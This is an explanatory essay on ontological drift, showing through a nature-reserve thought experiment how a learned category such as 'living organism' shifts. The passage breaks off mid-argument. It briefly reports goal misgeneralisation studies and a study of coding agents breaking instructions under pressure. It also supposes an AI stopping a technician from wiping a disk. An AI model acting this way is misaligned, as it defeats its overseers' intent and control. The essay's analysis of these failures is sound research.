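# Ontological drift in learned concepts: how a category such as "living organism" widens as a system learns, and why fixed definitions fail

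## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

Ontological drift is a change in what a learned category covers as the system revises its picture of the world. Suppose, for example, that the managers of a nature reserve give an AI system control of the reserve's gates, pumps and sprayers and tell it to keep living organisms from harm. They train it on several thousand pictures, with deer, newts, oaks and ferns labelled as living organisms and boulders, fence posts and trucks labelled as non-living. Some months later, they connect it to the microscopes and records of the reserve's research station. It learns of bacteria in the soil, viruses in the deer, cultured cells in the station's incubator, and programs that copy themselves between the station's computers.

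The wording of the managers' instruction hasn't changed, but the system must now treat each of these as inside or outside the category, even if nobody asks it to, because its next action depends on the answer. If bacteria count as living organisms, disinfecting a water trough is harm on an enormous scale. If viruses count, vaccinating the deer is also harm. If self-copying programs count, the system has a reason to stop a technician from wiping an infected disk. If none of them count, the system can sterilise a whole hillside of soil and register no harm until the oaks begin to die.

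### Categories, world models and goals

A category's extension is the set of things that belong to it. For the reserve's system, the extension of "living organism" at first includes animals and plants. A category widens when its extension grows beyond the cases the system's designers had in mind, as this one does when the system starts to include bacteria. Widening is one form of ontological drift. A category can also narrow, as it would if the system learned about metabolism and then stopped counting dormant seeds as living.

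A written rule such as "Protect animals and plants" is a sentence that people can read, argue over in hard cases and amend, and its wording stays the same until someone amends it. A learned category is a procedure inside the trained system, in effect a function that takes a description of a thing and returns a score for how well the thing fits. Training adjusts the function until its scores match the labels on the examples. Training constrains the scores for things unlike the examples, such as a virus, only indirectly, but the function still returns a score for them. Nobody chose those scores, and further training can change them without anyone deciding to amend the category.

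The descriptions that go into the function come from the system's world model, which is whatever the system uses to predict its observations. Engineers can build a world model by hand, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that AI agents usually learn theirs in training. Two theorems give reason to expect capable agents to have one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has learned a model that can predict how its environment evolves. *Math for AI safety* presents a related theorem about an agent that keeps choosing nearly as well as possible while an experimenter alters the mechanisms around it one at a time. Under certain regularity assumptions, the agent's choices reveal an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its goal, or an exact one if the agent always makes the best available choice.

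Neither theorem guarantees that a system's model will be organized in human terms. The second also applies only to what matters for the system's goal. If a system protects deer and oaks, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to model soil bacteria until the bacteria start to affect the deer and oaks.

An ontology, as the word is used here, is the set of kinds of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. In the older, philosophical use, ontology is the study of what there is. Computer scientists use the word for an inventory of the categories a computation needs, whether or not those categories are ultimately real, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains. People usually write such inventories themselves, but a learning system can also produce its own. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that solves interactive puzzles,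 knowing which actions it can take but not what they do. The agent extracts individual objects from its observations, sorts them into types and infers their properties and relations. It keeps a description of the result in ordinary language, an estimate of its uncertainty about the objects, and a program that predicts what each action will do. Most learned world models are much harder to read, because their ontology is implicit in millions or billions of numerical parameters.

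A goal needs an ontology because it has to be about something. Decision theorists write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. For the reserve one might write

$$U(s) = -\sum_{x \in s} L(x)\,h(x),$$

where $s$ is a state of the reserve, $x$ runs over the things in it, $L(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a living organism and 0 if not, and $h(x)$ is the amount of harm that $x$ suffers. The formula looks complete, but both the list of things to sum over and the function $L$ come from the system's world model. If the model gains a new kind of thing, the sum acquires new terms. If $L$ changes, old terms appear or vanish. The goal then favours different actions although nobody has touched the formula. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, puts the dependence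 in general terms: a system's goals have to use the same categories as its model, so when the model changes the goals must change with it, and the difficulty is to keep their effect in the world the same.

"Ontological drift" is a descriptive phrase, and most of the literature on the problem uses other names. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal refers to an ontology the agent has replaced. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, described the "ontological identification problem" of finding what a goal refers to (diamond, in his example) in a model that represents the world differently. Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that began in 2020, used "model splintering" for cases where a better model leaves an old concept without a clear application.

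### Three questions about one category

People who disagree about whether the reserve's system has gone wrong may be answering different questions. One is the factual question of what the system's category covers, which an engineer can investigate by presenting new cases and watching the scores, or by examining the system's internal workings. Another, also factual, is what the designers meant, and one can ask them. The third is the ethical question of which things deserve protection, which can't be answered from the system's scores or the designers' recollections.

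Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose the managers forgot to include lichens among the training pictures and the system later brings them under the category. The extension has grown beyond what the managers had in mind, but they would probably welcome the change when they heard of it. Suppose instead that the managers deliberately labelled wasps as pests to exclude. A system that leaves wasps unprotected does what they meant, but they may have been wrong to exclude them. Bacteria are a third case, since biology textbooks count them as alive, but few managers who said "living organisms" would want a system that refuses to disinfect a trough.

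Drift is therefore not necessarily an error. Comparing what a category covers now with what it covered before is enough to show that it has drifted, but calling the drift a mistake requires knowing what the designers meant or what deserves protection. In some cases, the designers may not have meant anything definite. For example, a manager who has never thought about self-copying programs may have no hidden opinion about them to discover.

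### Neighbouring terms

**Concept drift** is an established term from statistics that usually means something different from ontological drift. It comes from the study of data streams, in which a model receives inputs $X$ one after another and predicts a label $y$ for each. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define the "concept" as the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels at a given time, and concept drift as a change in that distribution. The drift is "real" if the relation between input and label, $p(y|X)$, changes, and "virtual" if only the distribution of inputs, $p(X)$, changes. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for a change in the relation and calls a change in the inputs covariate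 shift.

At first, a bare oak in the reserve in June is nearly always dead. Then a moth arrives whose caterpillars strip the trees each spring, and most of the bare oaks in June are now alive and will put out new leaves by August. The same photograph now needs a different label, so this is real concept drift, even though what makes an oak alive has not changed. A winter of heavy snow that fills the cameras with white pictures would be virtual drift. *CaDrift* (2026) makes the same point about cars, which remain cars whatever the weather.

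The difference matters in practice because the statistical tools depend on a correct label. Many drift detectors, as Cerqueira and colleagues explain, track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens. A ranger can label the oak by inspecting it, but inspecting a virus won't settle its label if the managers never decided whether viruses count. Without a label, these detectors have no error rate to track.

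Sources use the term "concept drift" differently, however. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, uses it for a system whose internal concepts diverge from human intent, a meaning close to ontological drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for symbols in computer code that different programmers come to use in different senses.

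**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early experiment in which a game-playing agent learned to reach a coin that always lay in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent could still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that this can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct. They describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When it was paired with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

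On their account, this happens because training can produce either of two functions that score equally well on the training data but differ on other inputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this precise by separating situations where pursuing the true goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behavior from situations where they lead to the same behavior. The danger is greatest when situations that distinguish the two goals are very rare in training and very common in use.

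Suppose every injury in the reserve's training data happened on the road. The goals "keep the deer from harm" and "keep the deer off the road" then earn the same score in training. If the system learns the second goal and a fire breaks out deep in the forest, it herds the deer away from the road and into the fire. It still classifies deer as living organisms, so its category has not drifted.

Ontological drift and goal misgeneralisation have a common root, since labelled examples of deer and ferns are compatible with many extensions of "living organism" and with many goals. But Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires an intended goal that the system fails to pursue in new conditions, and there may be no intended answer to whether a culture of cells counts as a living organism. Goal misgeneralisation also does not require any change in the system's ontology, since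 moving a coin is enough to cause it.

In **value drift**, a system's priorities change while its categories can stay the same. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Value Drifts* for shifts in the values a language model expresses over the course of training. They put 550 questions on contested topics to models at successive stages of training and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on real conversations, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and was close to its peak after about 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same model was trained on a different dataset, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The experiment tracked the models' stance on immigration, and its results don't depend on any change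 in their idea of what immigration is.

A system's priorities can also shift while it works, without further training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke their instructions more often as a task went on, particularly when comments pressured them by appealing to a competing value. They were more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected either. The study covers three models and three pairs of values, and its causal analysis is limited.

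The equivalent in the reserve is a system that, after reading visitors' complaints all summer, drains a pond to make room for parking. It still classifies the newts in the pond as living organisms. In the formula above, $L$ is unchanged, but a new term for visitors' convenience now outweighs the others. An observer can't tell from this one action whether the system's priorities have changed or it has stopped counting newts as alive. Asking it to classify a newt helps distinguish the two, provided that its answer reflects the category it acts on.

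A **classification error** is a mistake about a case where the extension the designers had in mind is clear. For example, the system mistakes a stick insect for a twig and lets a mower run over it. It already had a category for insects, the managers would all agree on what the picture shows, and a few hundred more labelled pictures of stick insects would probably fix the error.

The border with ontological drift is still gradual. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum. It runs from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what the old concept should now apply to. Cases in the reserve form a similar scale. An albino deer is a deer. Most managers would hesitate before agreeing that a slime mould, which creeps like an animal and spreads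 spores like a fungus, was the sort of thing they meant. They might still disagree about a virus after learning everything a virologist could tell them.

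## How a learned category widens

The reserve's managers never labelled a virus, but their system still gives viruses a score by extrapolating from examples of other things. Simple learners extrapolate by rules that can be written down exactly.

### Candidate categories and the size principle

Psychologists often model generalisation as a problem in probability. The learner starts with several hypotheses about which things a category includes and gives each a prior probability. Each example then raises or lowers these values, producing posterior probabilities. To judge how likely a new thing is to belong to the category, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

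How much an example counts depends on how the learner thinks the teacher chose it. Suppose the teacher draws examples at random from the true category. If a hypothesis $h$ covers $|h|$ kinds of thing, each kind has a probability of $1/|h|$ of coming up, and a series $X$ of $n$ independent examples has the probability

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n,$$

provided that $h$ includes all of them. If it leaves one out, the probability is zero. Among the hypotheses that fit every example, the smallest gains most, and its lead grows with each further example. Psychologists call this the size principle. It matches an ordinary inference: a teacher who meant to include bacteria would probably have shown one by now.

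Suppose the reserve's system considers four hypotheses about "living organism", each containing the one before. The narrowest covers 10 kinds of animal. The next adds 10 kinds of plant, making 20. The third adds 20 kinds of microbe, making 40, and the widest adds 10 kinds of virus and other replicators, such as self-copying programs, making 50. The four start out equally probable, so the priors cancel. Only the widest includes viruses, so after three animals the probability that a virus counts as living is

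$$\frac{(1/50)^3}{(1/10)^3+(1/20)^3+(1/40)^3+(1/50)^3} = \frac{0.000008}{0.001149} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The next example is an oak, which eliminates the animals-only hypothesis. With four examples, the same calculation over the remaining three hypotheses gives a 2.4 per cent probability that a virus belongs to the category. The fifth example, a bacterium, leaves only the hypotheses of size 40 and 50. The odds of the larger against the smaller are $(40/50)^5 \approx 0.33$ to 1, so the probability for the virus is now 25 per cent. That is about 35 times the first figure, although nobody labelled a virus. The oak and the bacterium raised it by eliminating narrower hypotheses that excluded viruses.

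These figures assume that the teacher draws the examples from the category, but often nobody selects them that way. For example, a camera in the reserve photographs whatever passes, and a ranger labels the pictures afterwards. In that case, the labels rule out any hypothesis that disagrees with them, and the rest stay equally probable regardless of size.

| Examples labelled as living | Virus counts, if the examples come from within the category | Virus counts, if they come from a process that ignores the category |
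|---|---|---|
| Three animals | 0.7% | 25% |
| Three animals and an oak | 2.4% | 33% |
| Three animals, an oak and a bacterium | 25% | 50% |

The two columns have identical labels but differ in whether the absence of microbes and viruses from the examples is evidence about the category. If a biologist chose the examples to show the system the full range of what the managers meant, the absence of microbes is evidence about what they meant. If the pictures came from trail cameras, it may only reflect the fact that these cameras can't photograph bacteria. A system that assumes the wrong process will be too confident or too hesitant about viruses. More correctly labelled pictures of deer won't show the managers which error it is making, so they would do better to record how they chose the pictures.

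The pictures of non-living things don't help here either, because boulders, fence posts and trucks lie outside all four hypotheses and so eliminate none of them. A single virus labelled as non-living would eliminate the widest hypothesis and reduce the probability to zero.

The size principle also narrows categories. If the system sees another 15 examples after the bacterium, all of them animals, plants or microbes, the probability for a virus falls from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent. Not every model of learning behaves this way. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that leading models of categorisation and of generalisation differ qualitatively, although the two problems are closely related. In many models of categorisation, each remembered example adds some support for everything that resembles it, so such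 a model can't easily explain why more examples of deer should make a virus less likely to belong.

The worked example also depends on the system's ontology, because the size of a hypothesis is a count of kinds. If the system learns from the research station's records to tell apart 200 kinds of microbe instead of 20, the four hypotheses have sizes 10, 20, 220 and 230. After the same three animals, oak and bacterium, the probability that a virus belongs to the category is now 44 per cent instead of 25, even though the system has received no new label and learned nothing about viruses. The finer description of bacteria has made the widest hypothesis proportionally closer in size to its rival, so the size principle penalises it less.

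### Broad distinctions first

A neural network learns by adjusting a large number of weights in small steps to reduce its errors, without keeping a list of hypotheses. *Semantic Cognition* (2004), by the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, describes a network that learned to predict the properties of animals and plants, such as whether a thing can fly or has bark. During training, the network's internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation.

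Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained the order by analysing a simpler network that they could solve exactly. It has two layers of weights and no other machinery, so that its prediction is $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$, where $x$ identifies an item and $\hat{y}$ is a list of predicted properties. The correlations between items and properties in the training data break down into separate distinctions. One sets animals against plants, for example, and links that contrast to moving and having roots. Each distinction has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the data it explains. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

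$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the pace of training and $\epsilon$ is the small strength at which the distinction starts. Apart from the logarithm, a distinction three times as strong takes a third of the time. Animals and plants differ in many properties and birds and fish in fewer, so the broader distinction comes first.

This order produces temporary errors. In a simplified example, a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and finishes learning one distinction before it starts on the next. Only the canary can fly. At first the network learns only what the four have in common, and predicts "can fly" with a value of 0.25 for each. When it has learned to tell animals from plants, the value is 0.5 for the canary and the salmon and 0 for the oak and the rose. When it can also tell birds from fish, the canary's value rises to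 1 and the salmon's falls to 0. The salmon's value has risen and then fallen, although no salmon in the training data could fly. Saxe and colleagues found this rise and fall in their solution, and compared it to young children's belief that worms have bones, which children cannot have learned from observing worms. They also proved that a network with a single layer of weights never makes such errors, because it learns all the distinctions at nearly the same speed.

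So the category "things that can fly" widened and then narrowed during ordinary training on correct data. An engineer who tested the network halfway through would have found the category too wide, and further training would have corrected it without intervention.

The same analysis shows when a group of things becomes distinct enough for a network to learn it at all. Suppose $K_o$ items share $K_f$ features, within a larger collection of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. A member of the group has each of the shared features with probability $p$, and the background probability of a feature is $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the group's coherence as

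$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and show that the network doesn't learn the group if $C$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a group of 40 items sharing 40 features passes the threshold ($C \approx 1.26$) and a group of 30 items sharing 30 features does not ($C \approx 0.71$). If the reserve's system resembled this network, it could study microbes for some time without forming a category for them, and then form one after a modest amount of further data.

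Language models are far more complicated, but small ones can show the same order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, invented a grammar in which every sentence consists of words from four broad categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. The last three divide into subcategories, and those of P and Q divide again. Each of the smallest groups of P words can be followed only by its own group of ten Q words. The researchers trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on these sentences. Its internal representations separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the smallest by step 134,000.

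The researchers then trained 100 more models and found that their predictions followed the same sequence. At step 15,000, one model's 40 most probable next words were exactly the 40 Q words, but the ten correct ones were scattered among the other 30. The model rated some sequences that never occur in the training data as more probable than some that do. This overgeneralisation never extended to N or P words, although they, like the 30 incorrect Q words, never appeared in that position in training. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the first three categories. It may not carry over directly to large models, because the language was artificial and the network had one layer and represented each word by only four numbers.

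*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports a similar sequence for English verbs. Early in training, the probability of a noun such as "airport" rises and falls at the same time for all the verbs of motion. Each verb acquires its own pattern only later.

### Categories forming in language models

Researchers can watch categories form in larger models because some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points in its training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of models trained for 143,000 steps each. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the weights that the smallest Pythia model in their study uses to turn its internal state into a choice of word. Each word has its own row of weights. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the rows which words belong to each of 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, in WordNet, a large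 dictionary database. The classifier's median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training, no better than chance, to 0.874 by the end. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

A model can also represent a distinction internally before its behaviour shows it. By step 512 of training a larger Pythia model, He and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from its internal representations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. If the same lag applies to "living organism", questioning the reserve's system early in training would miss distinctions it already represented.

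Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked individual features across 32 saved copies of two Pythia models. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable pattern in the text. Most of the features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000, and most then persisted through more than 60 per cent of the saved copies. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31). Around step 1,000, most features also changed direction, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. A network can encode the same category in a new direction, so this change need not alter what a feature responds to, but a tool that locates a category in one copy of a model may fail on a later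 copy.

Features for specific words can also give way to features for whole groups of words. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that help a model match a verb to its subject. After a billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one), a Pythia model relied on features for particular words and fragments, such as the noun "woman". By four billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, including "students" and "bloggers". Its accuracy then levelled off, but new features continued to form up to 286 billion tokens, including one for nouns derived from verbs, such as "reactions". Tracking accuracy alone would have missed these later changes.

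In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the same researchers saw features for single languages merge into features that cover several. One such feature responded to words for a boss in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The number of important features shared between languages was highest at the end of training, especially among languages written in Latin script, though for some languages it dipped midway through. The researchers named each feature by reading the passages that activated it most, so these descriptions depend partly on judgment.

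This movement from single words to groups can be consistent with the finding that broad distinctions come first, because the studies measured different things. The experiment with the invented grammar tracked which distinctions appeared in a model's predictions, while Bayazit and colleagues tracked which internal features drove one grammatical choice. A model could treat all nouns alike in its predictions while relying on word-specific features for verb agreement. The evidence doesn't support a rule that learned categories always start wide or always start narrow.

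Categories don't necessarily settle once they have formed. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly the training objective acts on the directions that encode a concept. They followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech and broad classes of noun, through 19 saved copies of two Pythia models. The effect peaked more than once in about 45 per cent of concept-layer pairs. For some concepts, it strengthened again after a classifier's ability to detect them had stabilised. The measure doesn't establish that a model uses the concept, and both models are small by current standards.

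Word meanings can take particularly long to stabilise. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), OLMo3's command of word forms levelled off after 10 to 100 billion training tokens, but its representations of word meaning levelled off only at about 2 trillion. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares 30 saved copies of another OLMo model and finds that its semantic structure kept shifting while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, was high, and converged as the developers reduced the rate to zero. A finished model's categories may therefore be stable partly because its developers stopped adjusting it, in which case resuming training at a high rate could make the categories shift again.

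### How children come to count plants as alive

In experiments reported in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), the psychologist Susan Carey asked children which things are alive and which have properties such as eating, breathing or having bones. She also taught some children that people have an unfamiliar internal organ and others that dogs have it, then asked both groups what else has one. Four-year-olds were much more likely to say that other animals have the organ if they had learned about it in people. By the age of ten, this difference had disappeared. Carey concluded that young children reason about animals by comparing them with people, and that they group animals and plants together as living things only at around ten, when they have learned more about how bodies work.

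*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022), a paper on how people classify robots, describes a mechanism that could produce such a change. What a child learns about causes changes her categories, and the new categories guide what she learns next. For example, she may at first think of nutrition as eating food and excreting the remains, which animals do and plants do not. If she later learns that nutrition supplies the processes inside cells, she can see that animals and plants have something important in common, and she may form the category "living thing". She then has a reason to look for other processes they share, such as reproduction.

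Later work challenged Carey's timetable. In *Revisiting Preschoolers' Living Things Concept* (2004), John Opfer and Robert Siegler taught five-year-olds one new fact each. Some learned that plants and animals, unlike artefacts, move towards goals, as when a plant turns towards light. Most of these children concluded that plants are alive. Children who learned that plants and animals grow, or that they need water, were much less likely to do so. The category could therefore widen at five if children learned the right fact. They seem to have already used purposeful movement as a criterion for being alive, and to have lacked only the knowledge that plants meet it.

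Another challenge concerned which children Carey had studied. In *Cultural and Experiential Differences in the Development of Folkbiological Induction* (2003), Norbert Ross, Douglas Medin and colleagues gave a version of her organ task to urban children and two groups of rural children, one of them from the Menominee, a Native American people. Only the urban children started by reasoning from people. Even the youngest rural children generalised according to biological similarity. The early comparison with people may therefore reflect city children's limited contact with other living things. Similarly, the order in which the reserve's system widens a category may depend on what it encounters first.

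Adults' categories also have disputed boundaries. Weisman lists germs, plants, spirits and robots as things that don't fit neatly as either animate beings or inanimate objects. Viruses, for instance, reproduce and evolve but are chemically inert on their own. Older children and adults mostly agree that robots are not alive, yet readily attribute plans and memories to them. So a system that learns from human judgments won't find a sharp boundary in them.

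### Four routes to a wider category

The reserve's category could widen in four different ways, and each leaves different traces for an engineer to look for.

The simplest way a category widens is through **new cases**. Suppose the system scores a fern species as living even though the species was missing from its training pictures. Its scoring procedure hasn't changed, so the first version would have given the same score to the same description. The designers have only now learned how the system scores this fern, though in principle they could have found out earlier by testing the first version on it.

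**New features** change how a system describes a familiar thing. The system may have had pictures of the green film on a pond from the start and treated it as a stain. Then the station's microscopes reveal cells that take in nutrients and divide. In the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, an item's position on a distinction such as living versus non-living is a weighted sum of its features, so each new feature the film shares with ferns would move it towards the living side. New features can also introduce new hypotheses. If a doctor learns that three healthy patients have hormone levels of 60, 30 and 50, a level of 47 seems more likely to be healthy than one of 80. If a teacher gives the same numbers as examples of a mathematical concept, 80 seems the better guess, because all three are multiples of ten.

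**Further training** changes the scoring procedure. Suppose engineers train the system on laboratory manuals that describe how to store live vaccines and kill viruses. It may then give the same description of a virus a higher score than before. Comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of descriptions would reveal this change. It would not show the change in the pond film's score, which happened because the film's description changed.

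In the fourth case, **human usage** changes first. Weisman discusses a proposal that children who grow up with social robots will come to treat them as a new kind of thing, neither animal nor artefact. She doubts that such a shift would be unprecedented, since people have long lived with other things that are hard to classify. If the reserve's staff began to call their robotic mowers alive and labelled new pictures accordingly, a system that learned from those labels would widen its category. Its output would then match how the staff now speak, but not what the managers meant when they set it up. Statisticians would call this real concept drift, because the same picture now has a different label.

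Each route can also narrow a category. The system may at first have counted the plastic ferns in the visitor centre as living because they look like the real ferns outside. When it learns that the plastic ones never take up water or grow, it removes them from the category. A system that has learned from the staff's labels would stop counting mowers as living if the staff changed their minds and stopped labelling them that way.

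Both kinds of change can be successful learning. A system that excludes the plastic ferns no longer wastes water on them. A system that groups bacteria with animals and plants can predict that all of them will multiply in favourable conditions and die in boiling water, so it can forecast how quickly a trough will foul in July. By the usual standards of machine learning, the wider category is better because it predicts more. But the system's goal also uses the category, so the same change adds every bacterium in the trough to the things the system must keep from harm.

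## Why a fixed definition of life does not settle the boundary

When the reserve's system begins to protect the bacteria in a trough, its managers could try to correct it by defining "living organism" exactly, but they would have to choose among many definitions. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 definitions of life, the earliest from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* suggests that there may be thousands. Researchers wrote them for different purposes, and some things that the system could easily encounter are alive under one definition but not under another.

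### Four definitions and seven cases

The best-known definition describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". People call it NASA's definition and often credit it to the biochemist Gerald Joyce, who quoted it in a 1994 foreword. In an interview with Mullen (2013), *Forming a Definition for Life*, Joyce explained that a NASA advisory panel had arrived at the definition in discussion around 1992. Nobody voted on it, and NASA doesn't use it to judge research.

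Joyce also explained the terms. "Darwinian evolution" covers reproduction, inherited variation and enough metabolism to drive them. "Chemical" excludes computer programs, because NASA did not expect to find supercomputers on Mars. "Self-sustaining" means the system contains all the information it needs to evolve. "Capable" applies to a population, because a single animal may be unable to find a mate or may be about to die.

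Three other definitions start from different features of living things:

- **Metabolic:** life maintains its order by consuming free energy (energy that can do work) from its environment. This comes from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*, published in 1944.
- **Cellular:** life is a system that couples a metabolism, a membrane and a template carrying information. The chemist Tibor Gánti first proposed this in 1971. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, summarises both this definition and Schrödinger's.
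- **Informational:** life is "self-reproduction with variations". Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that Edward Trifonov distilled this wording from 123 earlier definitions. It mentions no chemistry, cells or energy.

One test case is the mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, which is nearly always sterile. Another is the spore, a cell that has shut down inside a tough coat and can revive years later. The biological robots, sometimes called xenobots, are clumps of frog embryo cells, less than a millimetre across, that researchers shape to swim or crawl. They live on the yolk stored in their cells.

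The NASA column in the table uses Joyce's reading, under which an individual is alive if it belongs to a population that can evolve. The common judgement column is an estimate of what most people would say.

| Case | Common judgement | NASA | Metabolic | Cellular | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Alive | Excluded | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Dormant spore | Alive | Included | Excluded | Unclear, as its metabolism has stopped | Included |
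| Virus | Disputed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included, if it may use a host's machinery |
| Cell culture | Alive, but not an organism | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fire | Not alive | Excluded | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Frog-cell robot | Disputed | Excluded | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Self-copying program | Not alive | Excluded | Unclear, as the computer supplies the energy | Excluded | Included, if its copies vary |

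NASA's definition excludes the mule, which most people consider alive, but includes a culture grown from the mule's skin for as long as its cells keep dividing and passing on mutations. If the system applied the definition only to populations, as Joyce does, no individual deer would count as alive either. The system would then protect the herd as a lineage but would not treat the death of a single deer as harm.

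The metabolic definition wrongly includes fire, which keeps its form by burning fuel, so a system that used the definition would have a reason to keep a forest fire going. The definition also excludes dormant spores. Stepney's vocabulary has a separate term, "capable of living", for spores and dehydrated cells, which are neither alive nor dead. The term describes them well, but the managers would still have to decide whether to protect things that are only capable of living, which might include every seed in the soil.

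The informational definition excludes the mule and can include a computer program. Small changes in wording can change what counts as alive. Stepney also quotes the physicist Christoph Adami's principle that life is a property of a collection of units that preserves shared information far longer than the material carrying it would normally last. A program that people copied exactly from disk to disk for centuries might satisfy Adami's principle but would fail Trifonov's definition because its copies never vary.

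The cellular definition comes closest to common judgement, but a recent discovery complicates it. In 2025, researchers described *Sukunaarchaeum*, a single-celled organism known only from its genetic sequence. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), it has lost the genes central to metabolism, so it can neither process nutrients nor grow on its own, and it seems to depend entirely on a host. *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile is a novel archaeon with an unprecedentedly small genome* (2025) reports that it retains mainly the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins from it. Viruses normally rely on their hosts for the protein-making machinery. Gánti's definition requires a metabolism, so it excludes *Sukunaarchaeum* along with viruses, even though the organism's discoverers classify it as a cell. Biologists inferred its lack of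 metabolism from missing genes, and they may revise that conclusion if they manage to study the living cell.

The four definitions clearly agree on only one of the seven cases, the cell culture, even though all four would have sorted the managers' training pictures correctly.

Asking experts would not settle the boundary, because they disagree about what life is. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions from 68 researchers and used three language models to score how closely each pair of definitions agreed. The combined scores produced eight clusters of opinion, but each model's scores alone produced between seven and eleven, so the number depends on the method. In 54 per cent of the definitions, life was a matter of degree. However, the respondents were hand-picked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says researchers usually hold the opposite view,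 that living and non-living things differ in kind.

Treating life as a matter of degree would let the reserve's system give a virus a small value of $L$ instead of 0 or 1. But enough viruses can still outweigh a deer. If a virus has an $L$ of one millionth and a sick deer carries a billion viruses, the viruses together count for as much as a thousand deer, provided that each virus and each deer suffers the same amount of harm.

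### The argument against relying on a fixed definition

The case against fixing the boundary in advance has four premises:

1. A definition consists of terms, and someone or something has to apply them to each case.
2. Cases will arise that the definition's authors did not foresee.
3. A rule that fits every known case may sort new ones in ways that nobody chose.
4. A system that acts on the rule will meet such cases or create them.

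If all four premises are true, a fixed definition does not ensure that the system will protect what its designers wanted it to protect. A definition may still be useful, and there is a serious objection to each premise.

#### Terms need applying

Even people who accept NASA's wording apply it differently. Joyce told Mullen that a virus "doesn't make the cut", because its genome evolves only inside a host cell that supplies information the virus lacks. Hintze counts viruses as clearly alive under the same definition, arguing that no organism sustains itself without outside help. In *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk*, the chemist Steven Benner takes "self-sustaining" to mean that the thing needs no intelligent keeper to feed it. The cells in the reserve's incubator meet the definition on Joyce's reading, because they carry all their own genetic information, but not on Benner's, because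 they would starve without a technician.

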